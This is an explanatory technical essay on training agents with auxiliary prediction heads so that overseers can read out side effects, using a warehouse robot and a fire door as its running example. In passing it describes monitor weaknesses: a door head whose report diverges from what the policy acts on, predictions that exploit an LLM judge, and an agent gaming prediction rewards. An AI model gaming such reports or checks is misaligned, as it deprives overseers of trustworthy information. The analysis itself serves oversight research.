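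More data may not solve this. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard algorithms on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots. At one step per second, a warehouse robot would take almost 32 years to record that many. All four algorithms failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger didn't solve that task either. These agents had to choose good actions as well as predict, so forecasting damage under a fixed policy should be easier. But the problem also appeared in a simple puzzle with a chain of up to 4,096 states. As the chain got longer, an algorithm that looked one step ahead in each update got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead.

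Longer intervals between updates would help the robot too. If it updates its damage forecast hourly, a month takes 720 updates instead of 2.6 million. The designers could also wait until the month ends and train on the total. That avoids accumulated errors, but a robot produces only twelve such labels a year, and each is very noisy. If incidents happen independently at an average of two a month, the standard deviation is 1.4, and it takes 200 robot-months to estimate the average to within 10% (at two standard errors). By the time those labels are collected, training has probably changed the policy that produced them.

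Designers can avoid the wait by using old logs, but these record what an older policy did. For each step in a recorded history, the standard correction divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's. It then multiplies these ratios to get a weight for the whole history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the variance of this product can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In its simulation of 100,000 episodes, the estimated variance was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which is impossible for the true variance. This happened because the simulation drew too few of the rare histories with enormous weights. A month of one-second steps is far too long for this method. In some settings, designers can avoid the long product by weighting individual states instead of whole histories.

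### What counts as a person nearby

A prediction about the next second has none of these delay problems, but "nearby" has no exact meaning. A worker two metres away behind a steel shelf may be safe, while one five metres away who is walking backwards towards the robot may not be. The badge rule in the table also misses visitors without badges.

One solution is to define the concept by what would happen next. Sutton and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high reading on its bump sensor within a few seconds of random actions. A second prediction could then build on the first, such as whether the robot will be near an obstacle if it follows a wall to its end. "A person is nearby" could mean the probability that the robot would touch someone within five seconds if it moved at random. This definition handles the shelf and the worker walking backwards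 well. It also excludes a person standing behind a glass door, whom an overseer might well call nearby. The labels would have to come from a simulator, because a robot shouldn't move at random among people to collect data.

Even a precisely defined prediction may not be useful, because a bad predictor can score better than a good one on the usual measures of error. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) compares two predictors of a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One rises before the signal does. The other just repeats the signal's previous value, yet it has the lower total error.

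Kearney and colleagues found the same problem in a walled pen in the game Minecraft, where an agent had to predict whether it could touch something in front of it. One predictor used the camera image. The other had a single constant input, so its prediction could only move towards recent outcomes. The second looked better on a standard running measure of error. They then used each predictor's output to train further predictions about what the agent would touch if it turned left or right. The predictions built on the constant-input predictor were much worse when compared with the truth.

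A head for nearby people could score well in the same way, by reporting each person one second after they arrive. Designers should therefore look separately at its errors just before someone comes within range. The fire door needs similar care because, if it sticks open on 1% of passes, a head that always predicts "shut" is right 99% of the time.

### Enemies in Doom and territory in Go

Game researchers were using extra prediction targets, mainly to make agents learn faster, years before anyone proposed them for honest reporting. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom from screen pixels. Their first agents fired constantly, waiting for an enemy to walk into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and with a large one the agents never fired.

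Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agents couldn't recognise enemies. They modified the game engine so that during training it also reported which kinds of object were on the screen, and they trained the network to predict whether an enemy was visible. Within a few hours, the network was right 90% of the time. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4.0 with the extra prediction task and below 2.0 without it. The finished agent played without any information from the engine.

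An enemy on the screen affects the score in Doom, so the extra target helped the agent learn something it would have learned from reward alone, but much more slowly. The fire door doesn't affect the robot's deliveries, so there is no reason to expect a similar improvement from predicting it.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more carefully measured case. Programs of its type learn by playing against themselves, and a value head predicts who will win. Each game gives that head only one noisy label, a win or a loss. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, pointed out that the result follows from finer facts: which player owns each point on the board at the end, and by how many points the winner leads. He added heads for both. The loss for ownership is

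$$-w_o\sum_{l}\sum_{p}o(l,p)\log\hat o(l,p)$$

where $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. $\hat o$ is the network's prediction. The weight $w_o$ is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board, so a bigger board doesn't make this loss more important.

To measure what each of his improvements contributed, Wu repeated a two-day training run with one of them removed at a time. The complete program reached a rating of 1329 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Without the ownership and score targets, the program reached 1139, low enough that the complete program should beat it in about three games out of four. It also needed about 1.65 times as much training as the complete program to reach that rating. This was the largest effect among the six components he removed. Removing a different target, the opponent's next move, lowered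 the rating by 74 points and increased the training needed by a factor of about 1.30. Because Wu removed ownership and score together, their separate contributions can't be determined from these runs.

According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo doesn't use its ownership predictions to choose moves, so the gain came entirely from training the network to make them. Wu explains the gain with a game that the program loses because it misjudges one region of the board. The ownership labels identify that region, which the network couldn't infer from the result alone. He proposes that, in general, if a target is a sum or logical combination of smaller events, or correlates strongly with them, also predicting those events will probably help.

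The robot's monthly damage is such a sum. The designers could split it into scraped shelves, dented parcels and hard stops, for each aisle over the next minute. These labels arrive quickly, and an error in one can be traced to a particular place. They won't add up to the month's total damage, because some damage, such as wear on the floor, never appears as an event.

A successor, *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the case of the fire door. It trains teams of agents in which each one predicts its teammates' movements and future rewards. Huang and colleagues chose these targets because they may not affect an agent's own reward directly, so training on reward alone could miss them. A central controller that sees everything supplies the labels during training. In a predator-prey game and a football simulation,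 the teams did 16% better on average than existing methods. The system also encodes observations in a new way, so the predictions may not account for the whole gain. Unlike the fire door, which doesn't affect any delivery, a teammate's position still affects the team's result. Huang and colleagues don't need the prediction heads after training, but an overseer would keep them because they produce the answers the overseer needs.

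### Questions that nobody foresaw

Each of these targets covers a question someone thought of in advance, so a door head may not help with a blocked sprinkler. Kearney and colleagues note that no agent can predict everything about its world, so a longer list of targets will still miss some questions.

The robot's own future camera images are the obvious generic target, since the robot can't predict them without tracking whatever changes them. But the loss weights each part of an image by the number of pixels it fills, which is a poor measure of its importance. The gap beside an open fire door might fill 20 by 40 pixels of a 640 by 480 image, or 0.26%. If the door is open in 1% of the images, the gap accounts for less than 0.003% of all the pixels the robot has to predict. A network with limited capacity can reduce its loss much more by learning the patterns printed on parcels.

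Designers can also choose generic targets at random. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, generated general value functions by combining random features of the observations with random sequences of actions. Agents trained with these as extra targets in Atari games and in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, scored competitively with agents trained with carefully designed targets.

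Value equivalence helps explain why random targets might cover a question that nobody asked. In the four-state warehouse, four linearly independent functions were enough to determine the whole model, and four functions chosen at random are almost certainly independent. A real warehouse has far too many states for random functions to determine the whole model. And if the random features come from a camera that never sees the door, adding more of them won't help with questions about the door.

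Random targets have another disadvantage for overseers, who can't ask a question in terms of a random function of pixels. Zheng and colleagues measured how well the agents played, which doesn't require predictions that people can interpret. Even if training on random targets makes the trunk represent whether the door is open, someone still has to train a readout on labelled examples of open and shut doors.

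So the designers should use specific targets for questions that overseers ask regularly, such as those in past incident reports, and add some generic ones in case of surprises. Making many predictions isn't necessarily a problem. Modayil and colleagues ran 2,160 at once on a laptop in 2011 and updated them all in 55 milliseconds. But their predictions all used a fixed set of features, so they didn't have to share a trunk's limited capacity as the robot's would.

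### What the labels measure

Training a door head makes sense when labels are available only in some places or only for a limited time. If every fire door had a reliable contact sensor, the overseer could read the sensors and the robot wouldn't need the head. But the designers might fit sensors in one warehouse and then use the robot in fifty others. Lample and Chaplot similarly had the engine's information during training but not in competition.

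| Label source | Main cost | What the label "door open" records |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Building the simulator, after which labels are almost free | The state of a simulated door, which may not stick as the real one does |
| Sensor | Fitting and maintaining one on each door | Whether a magnet is away from its switch |
| Log | Little, if the warehouse already keeps one | That someone noticed the door and wrote it down |
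| Human judgement | A person's time for every label | What a person concluded from the footage |

In Go, the rules define who owns each point, so KataGo's labels are exactly the facts the program should learn. Few facts about a warehouse are defined by rules in this way. The Doom labels differ from what a player would want to know because they record only whether an enemy is on the screen, so an enemy around the corner counts as absent. A head for nearby people trained on similar labels would learn to report only the people the camera can see.

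Sensors have the same limitation. When the Critterbot predicted the time until it hit an obstacle, it was really predicting the time until reflected infrared light passed a threshold. The robot could get much closer to a surface that reflects little infrared before the light reached that threshold.

Logs depend on what people do as well as what the robot does. A repair log leaves out damage that nobody noticed, and it may give the date of the repair instead of the collision. If the technician comes on Fridays, a head trained on those dates will predict damage on Fridays.

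Human judgement can handle vague concepts better than the other sources, because a person can consider the shelf, the glass door and the worker walking backwards all at once. But collecting human labels for rare events takes a long time. If 1% of passes leave a door open, people have to watch about 50,000 clips to find 500 examples, which takes about 417 hours at 30 seconds per clip. The labels also contain the viewers' mistakes, which a head can learn to reproduce.

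In a simulator, the designers can leave the door open in half of the runs and collect 500 examples in an afternoon. But the robot then trains on data in which open doors are fifty times as common as in reality. Its head will predict an open door too often when the evidence is unclear, unless the designers correct for the true rate. They still need sensors on at least a few real doors to find that rate.

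## Connecting the predictions to the agent's network

Once the designers have a target and labels, they must decide which parts of the robot's network to train on the error in predicting the door, and whether the robot uses the prediction to choose its actions. Depending on these choices, the same prediction head with the same labels can leave the robot's world model unchanged, add the door to it, or become part of how the robot chooses actions.

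### Where each training signal goes

A neural network learns by following a *gradient*, which gives, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Each training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. If $\phi$ stands for the trunk's weights, $\psi$ for those of the policy and value heads and $\omega$ for those of the door head, the combined loss with a single target is

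$$L=L_{\text{task}}(\phi,\psi)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{door}}(\phi,\omega)$$

and the trunk's gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\phi L=\nabla_\phi L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\nabla_\phi\ell_{\text{door}}$$

Only the trunk receives both signals. Late parcels don't change the door head, and errors about the door don't directly change the policy head.

A stop-gradient between the trunk and the door head deletes the second term. The head still learns, but the trunk trains as if the head weren't there. A toy network shows the difference. Let $d$ be 1 if a rear camera shows an open door and 0 if not. The trunk computes one number, $h=wd$, and the head turns it into a probability, $\hat y=\sigma(uh+b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for the trunk's weight is

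$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=(\hat y-y)\,u\,d$$

Suppose training on reward has left $w$ at zero, so the trunk discards the door's state. The head's best prediction is then the average rate, 1%. On a pass where the door stays open, the gradient for $w$ is $(0.01-1)u=-0.99u$. With $u=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and a step size of 0.1, one step moves $w$ from 0 to about 0.05, and the trunk starts to carry the door's state. With a stop-gradient, $w$ stays at zero, and the head predicts 1% on every pass no matter how many labels it gets.

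A decoder behind a stop-gradient can therefore use only information already in the trunk. That is enough to predict a fact the robot has learned anyway, and training the decoder doesn't change the robot's deliveries. But a large decoder can also infer the door's state from raw evidence in the trunk that the robot itself never combined, and then the answer reflects what the decoder has learned more than what the robot has. Small heads reduce this problem. If the gradient can pass, they also force the trunk to do most of the computation for the prediction. Huang and colleagues used a single linear layer to predict teammates' rewards and two layers to predict their movements.

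| Wiring | What trains the trunk | Can the robot's choice ignore the door prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Head behind a stop-gradient | Task loss | Yes |
| Head that shapes the shared trunk | Task loss and prediction loss | Yes |
| Action values computed from the predictions | Prediction loss, if the designers keep the reward signal out of the predictions | Only if the final calculation gives it no weight |

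### UNREAL and the shared trunk

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, turned the shared trunk into a general recipe with an agent called UNREAL. It works like this:

1. The agent plays with its main policy. One part of the trunk extracts visual features from each image, and a second part, the memory, combines them with what the agent saw earlier. The policy and value heads read the memory.
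2. The agent stores its latest 2,000 steps.
3. Every 20 steps, it learns from the rewards it has just earned and also replays stored sequences to train on several extra tasks.
4. All the errors go into one loss, which adjusts the trunk and the heads together.

$$L_{\text{UNREAL}}=L_{\text{A3C}}+\lambda_{\text{VR}}L_{\text{VR}}+\lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_cL_Q^{(c)}+\lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}}$$

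The first term is the loss of A3C, the base algorithm, which learns a policy and a value function from reward. The terms marked VR and RP are the losses for two prediction tasks. In value replay (VR), the agent trains its value estimates on stored experience. In reward prediction (RP), it sees three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.

Pixel control (PC) is a control task that divides the image into a 20 by 20 grid. For each cell, the agent learns a policy that would change the pixels there as much as possible. The agent never acts on these 400 policies, and learning them only shapes the trunk.

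The overseer wants to know what happens to the fire door while the robot delivers parcels, which calls for a prediction task rather than a control task. The pixel-control output for a cell estimates how much the agent could change that cell if it tried. A version for the fire door would estimate how long the robot could keep the door open if that were its goal, and the trunk would have to encode how to do that.

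Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and games. UNREAL averaged 87% of a human expert's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone, and needed about a tenth of the data to match A3C's best result. These figures come from the three best runs at each point in training. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score, but the median was 250%, so a few games account for much of that average. Zheng and colleagues call the improvement on Atari marginal.

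A smaller comparison on three maze levels is more relevant to the fire door. Learning to control pixel changes helped most, and predicting them helped less. Reconstructing the whole image sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than having no extra task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction made the network focus on parts of the image that were irrelevant to reward. The fire door is also irrelevant to reward, although representing its state takes up far less of the network than representing a whole image.

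UNREAL's reward predictor needs changing for use with an overseer, because it reads the visual features directly and its gradient never trains the memory. A door head attached to the visual features would teach the robot to recognise an open door, but not to remember until the end of the shift that the door was open. Designers should attach the door head to the memory instead.

The predictor also draws half of its examples from moments just before a reward, because rewards are rare. This does no harm in UNREAL, which uses the predictor only to shape the trunk, but an overseer will read the door head's output. If doors are open in half of the training examples but only 1% of real passes, correcting for the true rate means multiplying the head's odds by 1/99. An output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%.

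### Training the trunk on predictions alone

Zheng and colleagues also used a stop-gradient in the opposite direction, to keep the reward signal from training the trunk. Only their randomly generated predictions trained it. The policy and value heads still learned from reward, but they could use only the features the trunk had learned from the predictions.

Their simplest demonstration uses an empty room of 7 by 7 cells. An agent moves at random and earns a reward in one cell of the top row, and the value head must estimate the future reward from every cell. The trunk learns only by predicting when the agent will bump into a wall. When the only target was the discounted sum of future bumps, the value estimates were poor. Bumps follow the same pattern at all four walls, so the trunk couldn't distinguish the top wall from the others.

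The researchers then made the trunk predict bumps after particular sequences of moves, such as up, up and left. Some of these predictions differ between cells at different distances from the walls, so the trunk had to tell those cells apart. With sequences of three moves, the value estimates became as good as those from ordinary training. Later, predicting 64 random features of the image worked as well as predicting the hand-picked bump signal.

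For Atari, the features were random functions of patches of the screen. A game with four possible actions had 528 predictions. An agent whose trunk learned from these predictions alone played better over 49 games than an agent of the same type trained entirely on reward, and matched it in 12 DeepMind Lab environments. This shows that a trunk can learn enough to play well without any signal from the reward. The baseline was a fairly basic algorithm, so the result doesn't show that random predictions are the best way to train a game player.

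This wiring has some appeal for overseers, because training on the reward can't replace the trunk's information about the door with information that earns more reward. But the prediction targets then have to cover everything the robot needs. A trunk trained only to predict the door would probably lose information about the parcels, just as the trunk trained only to predict the sum of bumps lost the information about which wall was which.

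### Making the decision depend on the predictions

A robot with a shared trunk can predict that a door will stay open and still drive as if it had no such prediction. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, removed that possibility by computing the value of each action from the predictions:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

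The list $\hat Q_F(s,a)$ contains general value functions, under the agent's own policy, for signals that people have named, such as fuel use or damage to a base. The combining function $\hat C$ turns the list into a single value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Lin and colleagues train the two parts separately. Prediction error changes only $\hat Q_F$. Reward error changes only $\hat C$, which treats the predictions as fixed inputs. If the reward signal could also change the predictions, training could turn the output named "damage" into whatever number helped the agent score, and the name would stop being accurate. (The agent earns nothing for accurate predictions here. If it did, it could gain by making its own behaviour easier to predict.)

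This ties the report to the decision because the state can affect the choice only through the named predictions. If two situations give the same predictions for every action, the agent makes the same choice in both. When $\hat C$ is a weighted sum, the agent's preference for action $a$ over action $b$ splits exactly into one contribution per prediction:

$$\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,b)=\sum_iw_i\big[\hat Q_{F,i}(s,a)-\hat Q_{F,i}(s,b)\big]$$

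For more complicated combining functions, Lin and colleagues average the slope of $\hat C$ along a straight line between the two lists of predictions. The resulting contributions also add up to the full difference.

Suppose the warehouse robot compares driving fast and driving slowly for the next ten passes. It predicts 9 parcels on time and 0.1 open doors if it drives fast, and 6 parcels and 0.01 open doors if it drives slowly. Its reward counts only parcels, so the combining function learns a weight of 1 for parcels and 0 for doors. The preference for driving fast is $1\times3+0\times0.09=3$. The overseer can see that the robot expected ten times as many open doors from driving fast and gave them no weight.

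But the door prediction then has no influence on the choice, even though it is one of the inputs. Another prediction, parcels on time, is the reward itself, so the combining function can copy it and ignore the rest. Lin and colleagues point out that a single signal equal to the reward would be enough for learning but would explain nothing, so they chose signals that break the task into parts. The parts must also cover everything the reward depends on, or the agent can't tell good actions from bad ones. Their proof that training converges needs a condition of this kind, and the proof applies to agents that store values in tables, not to neural networks.

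Connecting the predictions to the agent's network also doesn't make them true. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, a trained agent near the right edge of the track pushed left. The breakdown showed that the main reason was the cart's position, which is sensible. In the mirrored situation near the left edge, the agent still pushed left, towards the end of the track, and the breakdown showed that it was putting too much weight on the pole's angle.

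A second case comes from Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II. The agent won nearly all its games against the opponent it had trained with, but lost to a new one after spending too little on a lane under attack. According to the breakdown, it expected too much from the damage it would do in the other lane. The values alone would not have revealed the flaw in either case, but both examples are hand-picked, and Lin and colleagues left a user study for later.

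A prediction can also carry information about something other than what it is named for. Suppose the door prediction rises slightly whenever the loading bay is crowded. A flexible combining function could learn to use that rise as a sign of crowding, and the breakdown would attribute the robot's choice to the door. Separate training removes the direct pressure to encode extra information this way, but the combining function can still use a pattern that arises by accident.

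The design had little effect on scores in these experiments. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agents did as well as standard ones. In Tug of War, an agent with 17 named signals did at least as well as the standard agents. A network of the same shape trained only on the reward consistently failed to learn, perhaps because everything had to pass through 17 unlabelled numbers.

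### When the prediction is text

A language-model agent writes both its actions and its predictions as text, so nearly the whole network acts as the trunk. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the combined loss with very little extra machinery. The log of each episode already contains the environment's reply to every action, and the method adds a loss for predicting that reply word by word. This loss changes the same weights as the reward does. The reply comes after the action in the text, so the model can't use it when choosing the action. When deployed, the agent writes no predictions. With one small model, average success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, rose from 70.0% to 77.9%.

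Real replies contain product codes and random strings that nobody could predict, so Lu, Lin and colleagues use a loss that tolerates noise. If the model gives the correct word a probability $p$, the ordinary loss raises that word's score with strength $1-p$, and theirs does so with strength $p(1-p)$. Suppose the model gives "open" a probability of 1% because the fire door nearly always closes. When the door stays open, the strength is 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.0099 under theirs, so the model learns a hundred times more slowly from the event the overseer cares about.

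*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters the replies more aggressively. It splits each reply into sentences or similar units and calculates how probable the agent's actual next response would be if the agent had seen only that unit. The agent then learns to predict only the units that score well above the average for that reply. The filter would probably keep "Bay 4 is free", which makes the robot more likely to drive to bay 4, and remove "The fire door is still open", which has no bearing on the next delivery. The method improved task performance in the paper's tests, but it tends to remove facts that only an overseer wants.

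Word-by-word losses also penalise a correct prediction in different words. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a way to score the meaning instead:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and a log records each action and the state that followed.
2. The model sees the history and one of these past actions, reasons about it, and writes a prediction $\hat s$ of the next state.
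3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, encodes both the prediction and the real next state $s$.
4. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough, and 0 otherwise:

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }1-\cos\big(E(\hat s),E(s)\big)<\tau_d\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

5. The model writes several predictions for the same action, eight in ALFWorld, and training makes the better ones more probable. If two of the eight succeed, each of those gets a training signal of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

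The action and its result are already in the log, so the model can't change them to raise its score. It can only predict better or exploit a weakness in the measure of closeness.

The prediction stage raised success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% before the model had received any reward for completing tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% without the prediction stage. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the final scores were 43.7% with the prediction stage and 38.0% without it. A control run that used the same data but rewarded any well-formed output reached only 15.1% in ALFWorld, so most of the early gain came from rewarding correct predictions. People who didn't know which model had written each prediction judged 11% of the ALFWorld predictions adequate before training and 67% after.

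These judges had instructions to accept small errors that wouldn't affect the agent's next decision, so a wrong statement about a fire door could pass. The embedding could also miss the error, because "The parcel is in bay 3 and the fire door is shut" differs by only one word from "The parcel is in bay 3 and the fire door is open", and the distance between them may well fall within the threshold. The researchers found a related weakness in structured data, where a missing field hardly changed the distance, so they switched to a measure of word overlap for those replies. A language model as judge did much worse. It sometimes gave high scores to predictions that exploited its weaknesses, and when it could award partial credit, success in ALFWorld fell to 3.6%.

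For the fire door, designers can avoid the problem by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about the door and scoring the answer against the contact sensor.

### How much weight the predictions get

The effect of the weight $\lambda$ depends on the units of the loss. If the designers record damage in cents instead of euros, the squared error grows by a factor of 10,000, and so does its influence on the trunk. Jaderberg and colleagues set the weight for reward prediction to 1, but for pixel control they tried weights between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth and between 0.0001 and 0.01 in Atari, where the size of pixel changes varies from game to game. Zheng and colleagues tried five settings from 0.1 to 2 on six games and settled on 1.

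A rare event needs more weight than its average loss suggests. If the door sticks on 1% of passes, a head that always predicts 1% has an average logarithmic loss of 0.056, so perfect predictions can reduce the total loss by at most that much. The designers can raise $\lambda$, or show the robot open doors more often and correct the predicted odds afterwards.

With too much weight, the robot gets worse at its job. Let $g_t$ and $g_d$ be the gradients of the task loss and the door loss for the trunk. When they conflict, meaning that $g_t\cdot g_d$ is negative, a small training step increases the task loss if

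$$\lambda>\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}{-\,g_t\cdot g_d}$$

For example, if $\lVert g_t\rVert^2=1$ and $g_t\cdot g_d=-0.5$, any weight above 2 makes deliveries worse on that step.

Lu, Lin and colleagues worry about this because every word of a reply produces a training signal, while rewards are sparse. They therefore reduce the weight as the agent improves:

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}\Big)$$

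Here $\bar R$ is the average reward over several attempts at the same task, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. This schedule makes sense if the predictions are there to help with the task, but it is a poor one for the fire door. The weight falls to 0.05 once the robot delivers 95% of its parcels on time, and to zero at 100%, so later training could erase what the network has learned about the door. Designers should keep the weight on the door prediction above some minimum. They can choose that minimum by training with several values and comparing both the parcels delivered and the prediction errors on passes where the door stayed open.

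### A door head that the policy ignores

Even when the gradient from the door prediction reaches the trunk, the trunk can divide into two parts, one that tracks the door for the head and another that runs the deliveries. This may be harmless for a pure side effect, because the policy doesn't need to track the door and the overseer can still get a correct answer.

It matters more if the robot's behaviour depends on the door. Suppose the warehouse adds a rule that the robot must slow down near open doors. The policy might learn to detect open doors from the load on the motors as the robot pushes through, while the door head relies on the rear camera. If dirt covers the camera, the head may output "shut" while the robot slows down for an open door. The robot then has two estimates of whether the door is open, and the head outputs the one the robot doesn't act on.

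Language-model agents can also learn to predict without getting much better at acting. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the weakest of three models struggled to use what it had learned from prediction to make better decisions on τ²-Bench. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals, and that designers should judge prediction targets by whether they improve decisions, a standard the fire door would fail. A better score also doesn't prove that an agent uses its predictions, since *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports substantial gains even from training on mismatched observations.

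Researchers can look for a split by changing the trunk's internal state just enough to flip the door head's answer from "shut" to "open", then checking whether the robot slows down. If it doesn't, the policy probably gets its information elsewhere. Feeding the head's output into the policy as an extra input lets the robot use it, but the robot can still rely on the motors. Computing the action values only from the named predictions prevents this, provided those predictions are good enough for the robot to do its job.

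## Testing whether answers can be read out cheaply

A head trained to predict the state of doors may not help when the overseer asks about a blocked sprinkler. To find out what else the trunk encodes, the designers can freeze the robot's weights, train readouts behind a stop-gradient, and test which questions they can answer and how many labels they need. An experiment from 2020 is still the most direct example, although its agents are small by current standards.

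### Questions about a room full of objects

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, placed agents in a simulated L-shaped room with up to 20 objects. The objects were drawn from 50 shapes, such as chairs, teddies and rubber ducks, in 10 colours. An agent saw only a small image of what was in front of it. It earned one point the first time it visited each object, and once it had visited them all, it could earn the points again. Shape and colour made no difference to the reward, just as the fire door makes no difference to deliveries.

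At the end of each 30-second episode, a decoder had to answer a question such as "What shape is the green object?" with one word. The decoder was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It started from the agent's internal state and read the question, and a stop-gradient prevented the decoder's training from changing the agent. The green object might be out of view by the end of the episode, so the agent's state had to contain the answer.

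The plain agent learned from the reward alone. Two others also had to predict up to 16 steps ahead, given the actions they were about to take. One used a contrastive loss, which trains the network to distinguish the real future image from images from other episodes. The other, SimCore, had to generate the future image. Das and colleagues also trained an agent without the stop-gradient, so training on the questions changed its trunk directly. A question-only baseline received blank images and could use only regularities in the questions.

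| Accuracy (%) | All questions | Shape | Colour | Number of objects of one colour | Colour of an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | 29 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Plain agent | 31 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 9 |
| Contrastive prediction | 32 | 6 | 8 | 39 | 10 |
| Generative prediction (SimCore) | 60 | 72 | 81 | 57 | 59 |
| Trained on the questions | 63 | 96 | 81 | 57 | 72 |

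The plain agent visited every object more than once per episode, so its camera had captured everything needed to answer questions about their shapes and colours. But the decoder did no better on those questions with the agent's internal state than with blank images.

It did somewhat better at counting, scoring 38% against the baseline's 24%. One possible reason is that the number of objects determines when the points become available again, so knowing the count could help the agent earn reward. Das and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the idea that agents keep the information their reward depends on.

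The overall averages are a bit misleading because they cover nine types of question, and some are easy to guess. An overseer who cares about one type should look at the score for that type. On one type of comparison, the baseline was right 70% of the time and SimCore 73%. SimCore also looks almost as good overall as the agent trained on the questions, but it was 24 points behind on shapes. The trained agent isn't a true upper limit, since SimCore beat it by 72% to 60% on whether an object of a given shape was in the room.

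### One predictive loss worked and the other didn't

Both predictive agents earned more reward than the plain one, so both losses helped exploration. The contrastive loss also made it easier to reconstruct a top-down view of the room, but none of the versions Das and colleagues tried gave answers better than chance.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but a plausible one is that the agent can distinguish its own room from another by the rough arrangement of objects, without recording which colour belongs to which shape. It needs that information too when it has to generate the future image. If so, "train the robot to predict the future" is too vague an instruction for designers who want readable answers. A contrastive loss on the warehouse cameras might improve deliveries without enabling the overseer to learn anything about the door.

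The answers might also have been present in the plain agent but too hard for the decoder to find. Das and colleagues tested this by letting the decoder run for more steps before it answered. With SimCore, accuracy rose as the number of steps went from 1 to 12 and fell beyond that. With the plain agent, it stayed at chance for every number of steps, which suggests that the plain agent didn't contain the answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the decoder is a recurrent network and reuses the same weights at every step. Running it for longer adds computation but no weights, and a larger network might have done better than chance.

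The researchers also checked whether the decoder had merely memorised question-answer pairs by removing certain combinations from its training data. For example, the decoder saw blue cars and green tables, but never a blue table. On the missing combinations, SimCore's accuracy dropped somewhat but stayed well above chance and above all the baselines. They also repeated the experiment in DeepMind Lab with a new room, 20 shapes and 9 colours, without changing the training settings. SimCore again did best on colour questions, while the plain and contrastive agents did about equally badly.

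These results come from three training runs per agent. The agents could pick up and move objects, but the questions covered only simple facts about the present scene, not what an agent had moved or what would happen later. The simulator also supplied the correct answers automatically, so the experiment didn't test how few labels would be enough. The experiment is good evidence that prediction can make reward-irrelevant facts readable, but it doesn't cover side effects or long-run outcomes, which are what the warehouse robot's overseer mostly worries about.

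### What makes a readout cheap

A readout passes this test if a decoder below an agreed size, trained on fewer than an agreed number of labels, reaches an agreed accuracy on new cases. The designers have to fix all three limits in advance, because almost any readout could pass if they chose the limits afterwards.

For the labels, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an exact measure. Let $L(n)$ be the average loss on new examples after training a readout on $n$ labels. For a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$, the cost is

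$$n_\varepsilon=\min\{n:L(n)\le\varepsilon\}$$

The usual practice is the reverse. Researchers take whatever labels they have and compare accuracies, which can favour the wrong network. Whitney and colleagues trained readouts to recognise handwritten digits from three inputs:

| Input to the readout | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
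| Features from a network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Features from a network trained to compress the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the compressed features look best, but they are the only ones that never reach the target.

The fire door needs a stricter target than 0.1, because always predicting the average rate already gives a loss of 0.056. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every network would meet the target without any labels, even one that records nothing about the door. A safer target would limit the errors that matter, for example by requiring the readout to catch 90% of open doors with false alarms on at most 0.1% of the other passes. About 100 in 10,000 passes leave the door open, so a readout that just meets this target would report 90 of them and raise about 10 false alarms.

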